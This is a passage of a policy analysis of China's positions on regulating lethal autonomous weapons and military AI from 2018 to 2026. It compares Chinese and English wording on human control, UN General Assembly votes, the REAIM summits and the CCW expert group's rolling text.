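Other states also want to combine a ban with regulation. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the Secretary-General that collects the views of governments and other organisations, records that many states support a "two-tier approach". They would prohibit systems that cannot be used in accordance with international law and regulate the rest. On 31 August 2026 Brazil endorsed this approach in the GGE on behalf of 39 parties, including itself but not China, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Brazil described the approach as prohibiting some types of system and regulating the design and use of others. China's proposal also fits that description, so a government's support for a two-tier approach reveals little about which weapons it would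 ban.

The proposals differ first in what makes a weapon prohibited. The Secretary-General's report lists features that, according to various states, would make a system impossible to operate lawfully. They include being inherently indiscriminate, being unable to distinguish combatants from civilians, and having effects that nobody can reliably predict or limit. Any one of these seems to be enough. The swarm that attacks anything that moves would then be banned as indiscriminate, whether or not it could learn or be recalled.

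The ICRC's submission to the same report gives the clearest contrast. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they will function, or cannot predict and limit their effects as IHL requires;
- weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or that have a target profile representing people.

The ICRC would ban weapons that target people because a general target profile is unlikely to capture all the signs that someone is surrendering, wounded or otherwise protected from attack. It also regards killing a person through a machine process as an affront to the dignity of the victim and the agency of the person using force. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for very similar prohibitions. In the GGE's August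 2026 session, Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on weapons designed to target people, and the Holy See wanted one that also covered weapons likely to kill civilians incidentally.

In 2022 China asked the GGE to separate anti-personnel weapons from anti-equipment ones, and offensive from defensive ones, to make the discussion "more scientific and accurate", but it then used neither distinction to define its two classes. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at people who enter a forbidden zone. Under China's proposal, the same gun could be acceptable if guards could switch it off and it complied with IHL, though the ICRC doubts that such a gun could recognise someone surrendering.

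The ICRC would also restrict every autonomous weapon that it does not prohibit, so its scheme has no gap like China's. Users would have to aim these weapons only at objects that are military by nature, limit the place, time and number of attacks, and keep the weapons away from concentrations of civilians. They would also need to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where they could not, the weapon would need an effective mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself.

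The ICRC would consider the border drone lawful only if its users could predict its behaviour, its target profile matched military vehicles and not cars, it operated within limits on area and time, and someone supervised it where feasible. The ICRC would allow the radar-hunting munition to remain in service with a self-destruct mechanism. This is more permissive than China's description of an acceptable weapon, which requires that people be able to suspend it at any time.

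Some governments would prohibit autonomous weapons for lack of human control alone, which is one of five conditions in China's scheme. Thirteen states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, submitted a draft protocol at the July 2022 session where China presented its two classes. Their revised 2023 text would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot use with "meaningful human control", including those that work in ways nobody can predict or explain. It would regulate other autonomous weapons by requiring rigorous testing and limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

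The ICRC would also ban more acts than China offered to ban in 2018. Its list covers developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons as well as using them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, while China's offer covered only use.

### Chinese statements since 2022

China's fullest later statement on the two classes is its reply to the Secretary-General, dated 23 May 2024, which the United Nations translated from Chinese. China kept the same division between them, referring back to the five characteristics. It again opposed "blanket bans or restrictions" and proposed prohibiting the unacceptable class on the model of the laser protocol. For acceptable weapons, it asked only for "necessary risk mitigation measures". It did not repeat the requirement that people be able to suspend these weapons at any time, although it said elsewhere in the reply that military AI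 should always be under human control.

In 2022 China divided "autonomous weapons systems" into two classes, but in 2024 it divided "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) and said its five characteristics were those of the unacceptable ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, which used the five to define LAWS as a whole. If every LAWS is indiscriminate and unstoppable, none can be acceptable. The term must have widened, so that the old definition now covers only the systems China would ban. This wider meaning is closer to the one in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a LAWS as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. China did not explain the change, and its 2024 reply also called for states to agree on a definition before anything else. The change may be the result of loose drafting or translation rather than a deliberate decision.

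China also wrote in the reply that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing IHL could meet the challenge of these weapons, including whether they could discriminate between targets and make proportionate decisions in battle. China considers a weapon acceptable if it complies with distinction and proportionality. If the doubt is justified, few highly autonomous weapons could meet that standard, at least where civilians are nearby.

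Most later statements concern the timing of a treaty, not its scope. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) and the ministry's October 2025 statement both repeat China's 2023 position that a binding instrument should wait until conditions are ripe. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, deals largely with landmines and cooperation and mentions neither class. The omission doesn't mean that China had dropped the two classes, since its all-five test stayed the same through that year's GGE sessions. Mako found no new Chinese working papers in the GGE as of early 2026.

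Later Chinese statements repeat the idea of treating weapons differently by type, but more briefly. A Foreign Ministry readout from a summit on military AI, quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, again recommends "tiered and categorized" management. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, told a General Assembly committee that China had four principles for military AI, including "differentiated regulation", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). This probably refers to the 2022 approach, but in the reported remarks Sun did not mention the five characteristics or specify which weapons China would prohibit.

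## The 2021 position paper and the meaning of human control

Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented a position paper on military AI as a whole at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference on 13 December 2021. He called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind in the CCW, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. In one line of the paper, China asked for "tiered and categorized regulation", seven months before it presented its two classes of autonomous weapon.

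The paper is fewer than a thousand words long in English and consists mostly of requests to "countries" under eight headings. In it, the Chinese government made no separate promise about the PLA and named no type of weapon. The word "autonomous" does not appear.

### The eight headings

China proposed no inspections and no duty to report, so outsiders could check only what governments chose to publish or what became visible in a war.

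| Heading | What China asks of states | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop military AI prudently, do not seek "absolute military advantage", avoid miscalculation and escalation | Almost nothing, since China gives no threshold for "absolute" |
| Military policy | Never use AI as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony | Whether a war began, though governments usually dispute who started it |
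| Law and ethics | Make new weapons comply with IHL, reduce civilian harm, observe national or regional ethical norms | Whether a state reviews new weapons, if it publishes its procedure |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them, restrict the military use of AI data | Whether a stop command works, if the owner allowed a test |
| Research and development | Show self-restraint, keep people interacting with weapons, hold people accountable, train operators | Training and accountability rules, if published |
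| Risk management | Regulate by tier and category, avoid premature use, limit proliferation | Some exports. Premature use is often clear only after an accident |
| Rule-making | Hold dialogues and work towards a universal regime | Attendance, proposals and votes |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries, remove barriers to technology | Aid programmes and export controls |

Outsiders can most easily check the requests about meetings, aid and trade, which have the least to do with weapons.

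Under the heading of military policy, China accepted that countries would continue "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence. The UN Charter already forbids wars of aggression, so this heading adds little to existing law. China also opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. It would presumably not apply this to Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory.

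On law and ethics, China asked countries to prevent the misuse of weapons and the "indiscriminate effects caused by such behaviours". It thus attributed indiscriminate harm to the people who misuse a weapon, whereas in 2016 it had worried about the machines themselves and called national weapons reviews insufficient. In 2021 it asked countries to ensure that new weapons were lawful but proposed no safeguard stronger than those reviews. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that China must review its own new weapons as a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, but reveals very little about how it does so.

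The request to restrict "the military use of AI data" could be the most demanding in the paper. Armed forces need large amounts of data to train AI, so a serious restriction would slow most military AI projects. But China did not specify whose data it meant or which uses it wanted to limit, and its main later texts on military AI do not repeat the request.

The last heading is partly about trade. China opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and called for removing "man-made barriers" in science and technology. It named no country, but the likely target is the United States, which restricts exports of advanced technology to China.

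### Control, suspension, interaction and responsibility

China made four separate requests about the role of people, and a weapon could satisfy some of them without satisfying the rest.

In its 2021 position paper, China wrote that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". This is firmer than most of the paper, which describes what countries "need to" or "should" do. "Relevant" presumably means weapons that use AI, but China did not define the term or explain what people must be able to do for a weapon to be under their control.

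The same sentence adds that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". An army that gives its drones a recall command and a jam-resistant radio has made such efforts, even if an enemy jams the radio and the drones cannot be recalled. China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons was stricter because it did not mention efforts.

On research and development, China asked for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, with full consideration of the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. Interaction is much broader than control. An engineer who tests the software and a soldier who loads a target profile both interact with the weapon, but neither can necessarily stop it an hour later.

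The life-cycle idea predates this paper. The GGE's 2019 guiding principles raised the possibility of building human control into different stages of a weapon's life, according to *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), a 2023 Tsinghua CISS report by Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su based partly on 21 interviews with delegates. The idea makes sense because engineers have to correct some faults before a weapon is fielded. But it also lets a government cite careful design when critics object that nobody supervised an attack.

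Finally, China asked countries to treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility" and to set up ways of holding them accountable. These measures determine who must answer for an attack, usually after it has happened. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody was able to control.

### The Chinese wording

When Li Song presented the paper, he summarised it in Chinese and called on countries to keep AI weapons 永远处于人类控制之下, "forever under human control", according to Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021) ("China speaks out on regulating military applications of AI"). The paper's English text has no word for "forever" or "always" in the corresponding passage. In Huanqiu's account, Li did not mention suspension, human-machine interaction or final responsibility.

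China also published a later statement in both Chinese and English, which allows a closer comparison. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI. The Secretary-General summarised the replies in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), "without prejudice to their individual positions", so the summary does not commit any government to another's view. China's reply is titled *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* in Chinese and *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) on the Foreign Ministry's English site.

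| Chinese term | Literal meaning | Official English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 永远处于人类控制之下 (Li, 2021) | forever under human control | "under human control" (2021 paper) | English is weaker on duration |
| 可控性 (Li, 2021, and the 2025 reply) | controllability | "manageability" in 2021, "controllability" in 2025 | The 2021 English is weaker |
| 由人控制 (2025 reply) | controlled by people | "under human control" | English is slightly weaker |
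| 最终责任主体 (2025 reply) | final bearer of responsibility | "final subject of responsibility" | Equal in strength, but the English is obscure |
| 以人为本 (Li, 2021, and the 2025 reply) | taking people as the basis | "people-centered" | About equal |
| 规范 (title of the 2021 paper) | to bring into line with norms | "regulating" | English sounds stronger |

The phrase 由人控制 describes people as actively controlling a weapon, while "under human control" can also describe a weapon that people could control if they chose to. The difference is slight, and Chinese officials use both constructions, so inferring a policy from it would be unwise.

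The word 可控 ("controllable") describes a property of the technology. A parked car is controllable even when nobody is in it. So when China calls for military AI to be 安全、可靠、可控 ("secure, reliable, and controllable"), it is not asking for a person to supervise each attack. The phrase 以人为本 is a general political slogan about putting people first, an idea governments also apply to schools and hospitals, and it is not a term of control either.

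The title is the only important case where the English sounds stronger than the Chinese. "Regulating" suggests binding rules, but 规范 also covers voluntary norms, and as a noun it means "norm" or "standard". When Li spoke of stricter oversight of military AI, he instead used 监管, which means to supervise and regulate.

### The wording in later texts

At a press conference on 30 November 2023, a reporter asked the Defence Ministry about a possible agreement with the United States on military AI. According to the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) ("Jointly regulating and developing military applications of AI"), its spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, wanted to ensure that relevant weapon systems remained "forever under human control" (永远处于人类控制之下), the same phrase the diplomat Li had used.

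The 2025 reply to the Secretary-General keeps human control and final responsibility. It omits human-machine interaction and the ability to suspend a weapon, although it cites the 2021 paper as China's systematic view of the subject.

China released two more texts dated 27 November 2025. One was *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet. It is more authoritative than a position paper because it presents the policy of the whole government. Jiang notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that it was the first such white paper with a chapter on security in emerging fields, including AI.

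The white paper calls for "human primacy" and for people, not weapons, to decide the outcome of wars. The second idea dates back in the Chinese Communist Party to at least 1938, when Mao Zedong argued that people, not weapons, were the decisive factor in war. This claim about what wins wars does not settle who should approve a target.

The position paper says that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The stated purpose of control is therefore to ensure that weapons follow orders. This covers a drone that attacks outside its assigned area, but not one that kills civilians while carrying out its orders exactly, although that attack may be unlawful. The paper separately requires military AI to comply with international humanitarian law, so China did not ignore the problem, but it did not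 present protecting civilians as a reason for human control.

The white paper is also less ambitious about AI than about space. It calls a legally binding agreement "the fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space, but for military AI it supports a "governance framework based on broad consensus", and the passage does not mention prohibiting any autonomous weapon. Unlike the 2021 paper, it makes a statement about China's own conduct, declaring that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race".

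The other text was the working paper that China (2025) submitted late to that month's CCW meeting. Its one paragraph on military AI covers peace, IHL and civilian casualties but omits human control in both the English and Chinese versions. The white paper bears the same date and does include human control, so the omission is not evidence that China had changed its position. The Chinese version of the working paper describes the CCW as an important platform for 规范 (setting norms for) the military use of these technologies, while the English version refers only to "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations on options".

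The Defence Ministry returned to the subject on 11 March 2026, when a reporter asked about the Pentagon's reported demand that American companies allow it unrestricted use of their AI. According to the ministry's bilingual *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin replied that military AI should be 由人主导, "led by people". MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) translated this as "human-led", but the ministry's English version uses "human primacy", which is vaguer because it need not mean that people make the decisions.

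The English answer also says that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", a clause missing from the Chinese answer. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) repeated it for foreign readers. The translators may have reused the English text of the white paper, which contains both phrases.

Jiang Bin also criticised giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" and letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". These remarks cover both weapons and software that advises commanders, so they go beyond the 2021 paper's sentence on control. But "excessively" implies that some influence is acceptable, and he was criticising the United States, not announcing a rule for the PLA.

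In June, Ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

On 24 September 2026 Jiang Bin answered another question about American military AI. He said that people should lead military applications of AI, and that weapon systems should be 始终处于人类控制下, "always under human control", and operate within international rules. The source is a one-paragraph Sina Finance news flash, *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026) ("Military applications of AI should be led by humans"). This time the Chinese includes the clause on weapons and omits the word "relevant". Read literally, the clause covers every weapon system, but a spokesman's short answer is weak evidence that China meant to widen its position.

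These shorter statements from 2023 to 2026 keep the general phrase about control, but none mentions being able to suspend a weapon at any time, the one ability that an engineer could test. China may regard that ability as part of "control", and it still cites the 2021 paper, so the request formally stands.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate" judgment

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." Mako defines this as people keeping enough oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged states at the same review conference to begin negotiating a treaty that would preserve meaningful human control over the use of force and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

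Mako also describes China as insisting on meaningful human control. But China rejected that phrase in 2016 as too vague, and its main texts on military AI since 2021 refer only to "human control". The shorter phrase is no more precise, and it loses the implication that a person's role can be too small to count. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the GGE about such minimal roles, saying that recent conflicts had shown "nominal" and "performative" control.

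The United States objects to the word "control" as well as to "meaningful". At the GGE's March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but the American delegation rejected the term "human control". It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American diplomats still hold that the right level of human input varies. For example, a system defending against incoming drones may need less of it during an attack than a loitering munition over a city. They add that IHL already requires human judgment and that accountability stays with people.

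The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", concerns the decision to use force, while China's phrase concerns the state of the weapon. Judgment does not guarantee control, because a commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no way of influencing the weapon afterwards. An operator can also have complete control of a weapon and use it with poor judgment.

In practice the two positions are closer than their wording suggests. China asked for "necessary" interaction that accounts for the battlefield and the weapon, which leaves about as much discretion as "appropriate". Both governments also hold people ultimately responsible. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su observe that the ambiguity of "human control" gives each side room to explain its own position. They also wrote in 2023 that developed countries led by the United States were gradually accepting the term, but the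 American refusal three years later suggests this acceptance did not last.

### A swarm released for an hour

Suppose a commander sends forty drones into an area five kilometres square for one hour, with orders to attack armoured vehicles. The drones choose which vehicles to hit, and their software does not change in flight. An operator follows the swarm on a screen and can recall it. After twenty minutes the enemy jams the radio link for another twenty. While the link is down, a line of farm vehicles enters the area, and some resemble armoured carriers from above.

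IHL applies throughout, whichever formula the commander's government has adopted. The table shows what each formula would add on a reasonable reading.

| Formula | Before release | While the link works | While the link is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 paper | Train the operator, provide a recall command, make someone responsible | Keep the recall command available, with whatever interaction is "necessary" | No clear breach if the army made real efforts to protect the link |
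| China's 2025 white paper | Authorize the mission and set its limits | Stop any drone that exceeds its orders | No clear breach if the drones keep to their orders |
| China's September 2026 statement | Have people lead the operation | Keep the swarm under control | A breach if "always" is literal, unless preset limits count as control |
| "Meaningful human control" | Know what is in the area and how the swarm will behave, and set limits to match | Oversee the choice of targets well enough to intervene | The swarm should pause or leave, unless the commander could rule out civilians arriving |
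| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judge whether this swarm is suitable for this place and hour | Supervise as much as the circumstances require | May continue within its time and area if that was a sound judgment beforehand |

The commander could meet every requirement in China's 2021 paper and still have no way to save the farm vehicles. The same could happen under the American standard if the area had been empty for weeks and the commander had good reason to expect it to stay empty. Advocates of meaningful human control would ask whether an hour was too long for anyone to be confident about who might drive in, and they might accept ten minutes.

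China's texts set no limit on time or area. If the commander extended the hour to a week and the square to a province, the 2021 paper would require nothing new except perhaps more interaction. The American directive also sets no maximum, but it would require the swarm to stay within the time and area the commander intended. A commander who expected jamming could compensate for the lost supervision with a smaller area, a shorter flight and a geofence around the nearest road.

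Some people would prefer the operator to approve every attack. If each drone proposed three targets, the operator would have to make 120 decisions in an hour, or one every thirty seconds. The Lieber Institute reports that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds on a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, and that their approval was frequently a rubber stamp. Such approval would count as human control on a literal reading of China's words, and possibly as judgment on a literal reading of the American ones, but it would probably not be meaningful.

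### Whether the paper restricts anything

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the position paper "gibberish" two weeks after its release. The article's main complaint, that China had not mentioned restricting machines that choose and fire on targets autonomously, is largely correct. The position paper's sentence on human control could exclude some weapons, but no government has to give up any particular weapon until someone defines "control" and "relevant". The article also quoted the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought Beijing wanted to look responsible and might fear that it could not catch up with other powers. Her explanation is plausible but hard to test.

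More specific wording was available at the time. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarised AI and a US-China response"), Zhu Rongsheng (2021) of Tsinghua University wrote that scholars had proposed various ways of classifying AI weapons, citing a forum held in Beijing nine days before China presented its paper. According to Zhu, their proposals generally included bans on machines that evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, and on AI in nuclear weapons. China's paper contains neither ban. Although its principles are very short, the Defense Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control Network's draft *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes "Forbid the use of lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS)".

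The paper can be defended on the grounds that it was meant to set general norms and covered much more than autonomous weapons. A ban on one type of weapon would not cover AI that misreads a radar image or recommends the wrong building. Governments that have barely begun to discuss such uses may need shared principles before they can agree on rules. China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) described the paper in similar terms, as an effort to prevent an arms race and lead international governance. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its praise carries little weight, but other governments have also started with generalities. The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* states that military AI should be "ethical, responsible" and used within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

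Zhu made a more practical argument the day after China submitted the paper, suggesting that China and the United States exchange and explain their official documents on AI, including this one and the Pentagon's ethical principles, to reduce the risk of misreading each other's intentions. A general text is useful for this because an American official can ask what "human suspension at any time" means for a particular drone. Zhu and colleagues later grouped China's paper with American and NATO policies as "soft" ethical rules, which fairly describes its form.

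The Pentagon's phrase is vague, but it belongs to a directive that binds the department and requires it to complete realistic testing and legal review before fielding a weapon. China's paper, by contrast, was addressed to other governments and includes no such procedure. Because of the Pentagon directive, The Next Web's further claim that neither country had any rules restricting these weapons is too sweeping in the American case.

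The argument for general norms would be stronger if China had kept making them more exact over time. It did so once, in 2022, by requiring that people be able to suspend the weapons it considers acceptable. Its 2025 reply to the Secretary-General also proposed a risk-based system of testing and assessment. Such tests could eventually show whether a recall command works under jamming, but China did not say who would run them, and it left each country to develop its own laws.

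## How China votes and negotiates

Votes and negotiations test China's positions more than its own position papers do, because other governments write much of the text and China has to accept, reject or change it. China has abstained in UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons and has spoken less often in the Geneva talks than the most active delegations. Russia and the United States have raised most of the open objections. China has been more willing to support UN talks on military AI in general.

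### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS each year from 2023 to 2025, with Austria as the main sponsor. In 2024 and 2025 it also adopted resolutions on other military uses of AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea put forward. A separate resolution covers AI in nuclear command. Drafts go to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly.

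| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 78/241, on LAWS | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 80/57, on LAWS | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 80/58, on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Almost certainly for |

The 2025 figures come from *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The chapter lists the states that opposed the military AI resolution or abstained on it, and China is not among them. China almost certainly voted in favour rather than missing the vote, because 177 states took part in each of that day's two votes and China was present for the one on LAWS.

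Bruun and colleagues do not give China's votes for 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the First Committee's vote in autumn 2026, but the total doesn't show how China voted.

China abstained on the 2025 resolution on LAWS, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Six states voted against it: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. In 2024, the United States had supported the resolution on LAWS and Israel had abstained. Mako reports for the Lieber Institute that China also abstained on the 2025 draft in the First Committee on 6 November, when 156 states supported it.

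Neither Mako nor Bruun and colleagues report a Chinese explanation of the vote, so the reason has to be inferred. The 2025 resolution left the subject with the CCW. The Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged "further exchanges", but it arranged no new meetings. In 2024 it had ordered two days of consultations in New York, the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the UN had mandated at its headquarters. A wish to protect the CCW from a rival forum is therefore a poor explanation for the 2025 abstention, though it might explain an objection to the 2024 text.

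The more likely obstacle is the resolution's reference to negotiations. In October 2025 China told the First Committee that it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In its view, that required first agreeing on what LAWS are and which of them to regulate. Voting for the resolution would have implied that negotiations should follow the GGE's current work, whether or not China thought those conditions had been met.

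China has taken part in the follow-up to resolutions on which it abstained. It abstained on the 2023 resolution but still answered the resolution's request for states' views. China's May 2024 reply repeated its division of weapons into two classes.

The military AI resolution required less of governments. It scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states, the ICRC, universities and companies. Ambassador Shen Jian made his remark about human control "at all times" at this meeting. China voted for the resolution, which committed it to little because the exchanges could not produce rules. The United States voted against even this, so by the end of 2025 China's record in the Assembly was more favourable to UN work on military AI than the American one.

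### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits outside the UN. Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
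| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources disagree on whether China endorsed the text of the 2023 summit in The Hague. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, a report on the third summit, says in a line of background that China did not endorse the texts of the first two. Reuters reported from The Hague in 2023 that China and the United States were both among the more than 60 signatories. The Reuters report is better evidence because it was written at the time, three years before UNN's.

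China's clearest departure came in Seoul, where it declined to sign the Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint went further than the call from The Hague and included a provision to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions concerning nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Despite what the headline suggests, China probably did not reject the idea of human control, because Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when he met Biden two months later. China might have objected to the breadth of "all actions", another part of the document, or the practice of writing such texts outside the UN.

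The organisers in A Coruña asked governments to affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command and share some information about their national arrangements. According to ThePrint, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared accepting tighter ones than their adversaries. UNN reports that Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies.

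The Chinese delegate, Li, said that China would avoid an arms race and "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs. Li also said that China would continue "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces. China's assurances do not include the information exchange that the summit's text encouraged. But 50 of the 85 governments present declined to sign, so China's refusal does not set it apart as its refusal in Seoul does.

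At the three summits, China endorsed the most general text and refused to endorse the two more specific ones. The Netherlands and South Korea, which organised summits, also sponsored the UN resolution that China almost certainly supported in 2025, so hostility to the organisers cannot fully explain the refusals. Unlike the summit texts, that resolution was a UN text and only arranged a discussion. It is unclear from China's choices so far which of these differences mattered more.

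### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE three years to agree on the contents of a possible instrument. The experts had to work by consensus and leave open whether the result would be a treaty. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted the group's "rolling text" and revised it as delegations worked through it. Its five parts covered the description of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to help states comply with the law, and accountability.

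The drafts described a LAWS as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. This is close to the usual definition and much wider than China's 2018 definition, which sets five conditions. Only two of the five, lethality and autonomy, have a counterpart in the drafts, and the drafts' version of autonomy is looser because a person may still be supervising. The drafts' description would cover the radar-hunting munition and a ship's defence gun when it fires on its own, neither of which meets China's definition.

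China could accept this without giving up its narrow ban. Since 2022 it has used the five characteristics only to define the weapons it would prohibit. If it continues to do so, the rolling text can describe all the weapons under discussion, and the five characteristics can serve as China's proposal for which of them to prohibit. The disagreement would then move from the first part of the text to the third, on prohibitions, where many states want to ban any LAWS that cannot be used lawfully.

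Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China was among a few states, with Israel, Russia and the United States, that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons. These states pointed out that the word is in the GGE's title and mandate. Most others wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on the weapon itself, and that the word might exempt systems that only injure people or damage objects. For example, a manufacturer could describe a drone that destroys unmanned radar stations as non-lethal, even though it would kill a technician standing beside one.

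The ICRC suggested a compromise that kept the word "lethal" but added that a system is not excluded merely because it has no lethal effect or because soldiers can use it without killing anyone. Israel and the United States initially supported this. China's 2018 condition already depended on whether a weapon carries enough explosive to kill, so the compromise would change little for a missile aimed at a radar. It would matter more for weapons too weak to kill, which China's wording excludes.

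Delegations also argued over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that can do all three things, partly because they feared that a broader description would include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the text too narrow. Bruun and colleagues do not place China on either side.

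China's position is unclear in the debate on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the rolling text's phrase for what people must contribute. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the phrase as a measure to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that IHL already implicitly requires such control, while the United States considered it only useful guidance. China says that weapons must be under human control, which sounds closer to the first view, but it has asked for "necessary" interaction without stating that existing law requires a particular amount.

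China did not speak often. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the statements in the formal meetings. In March 2026, Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil, in that order, spoke ten times or more. By the last morning of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had done so. China therefore made fewer than ten statements in each count. The counts exclude private consultations, where a large delegation can have more influence than its public statements suggest.

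### The states ready to negotiate

By 2025 the main question was whether the rolling text was good enough to start negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" within the CCW. Bruun and colleagues' list of the 42 includes France, Germany, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but not China. The group did not specify that the result had to be binding, so a government could have joined without committing itself to a treaty.

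Support for negotiations then grew from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 72 after the March 2026 session and 76 by the end of the final session, according to Automated Decision Research. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128. The count includes the 47 countries that supported an updated version of Brazil's statement in the final session, as well as states that gave their support individually. China's public position did not amount to such support, because it still wanted agreement on definition and scope before negotiations, while the 76 were willing to settle the remaining issues by negotiating.

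### The September 2026 session

The GGE held its last session under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted on the final day that the group would agree on anything, because of American and Russian opposition. The talks ran past midnight, and the delegations adopted a report by consensus early on Saturday. Løvold calls it heavily watered down and holds the United States and Russia responsible. The 76 states had endorsed drafts dating from May 2025 to the start of this session, so their support did not automatically extend to the weaker final text.

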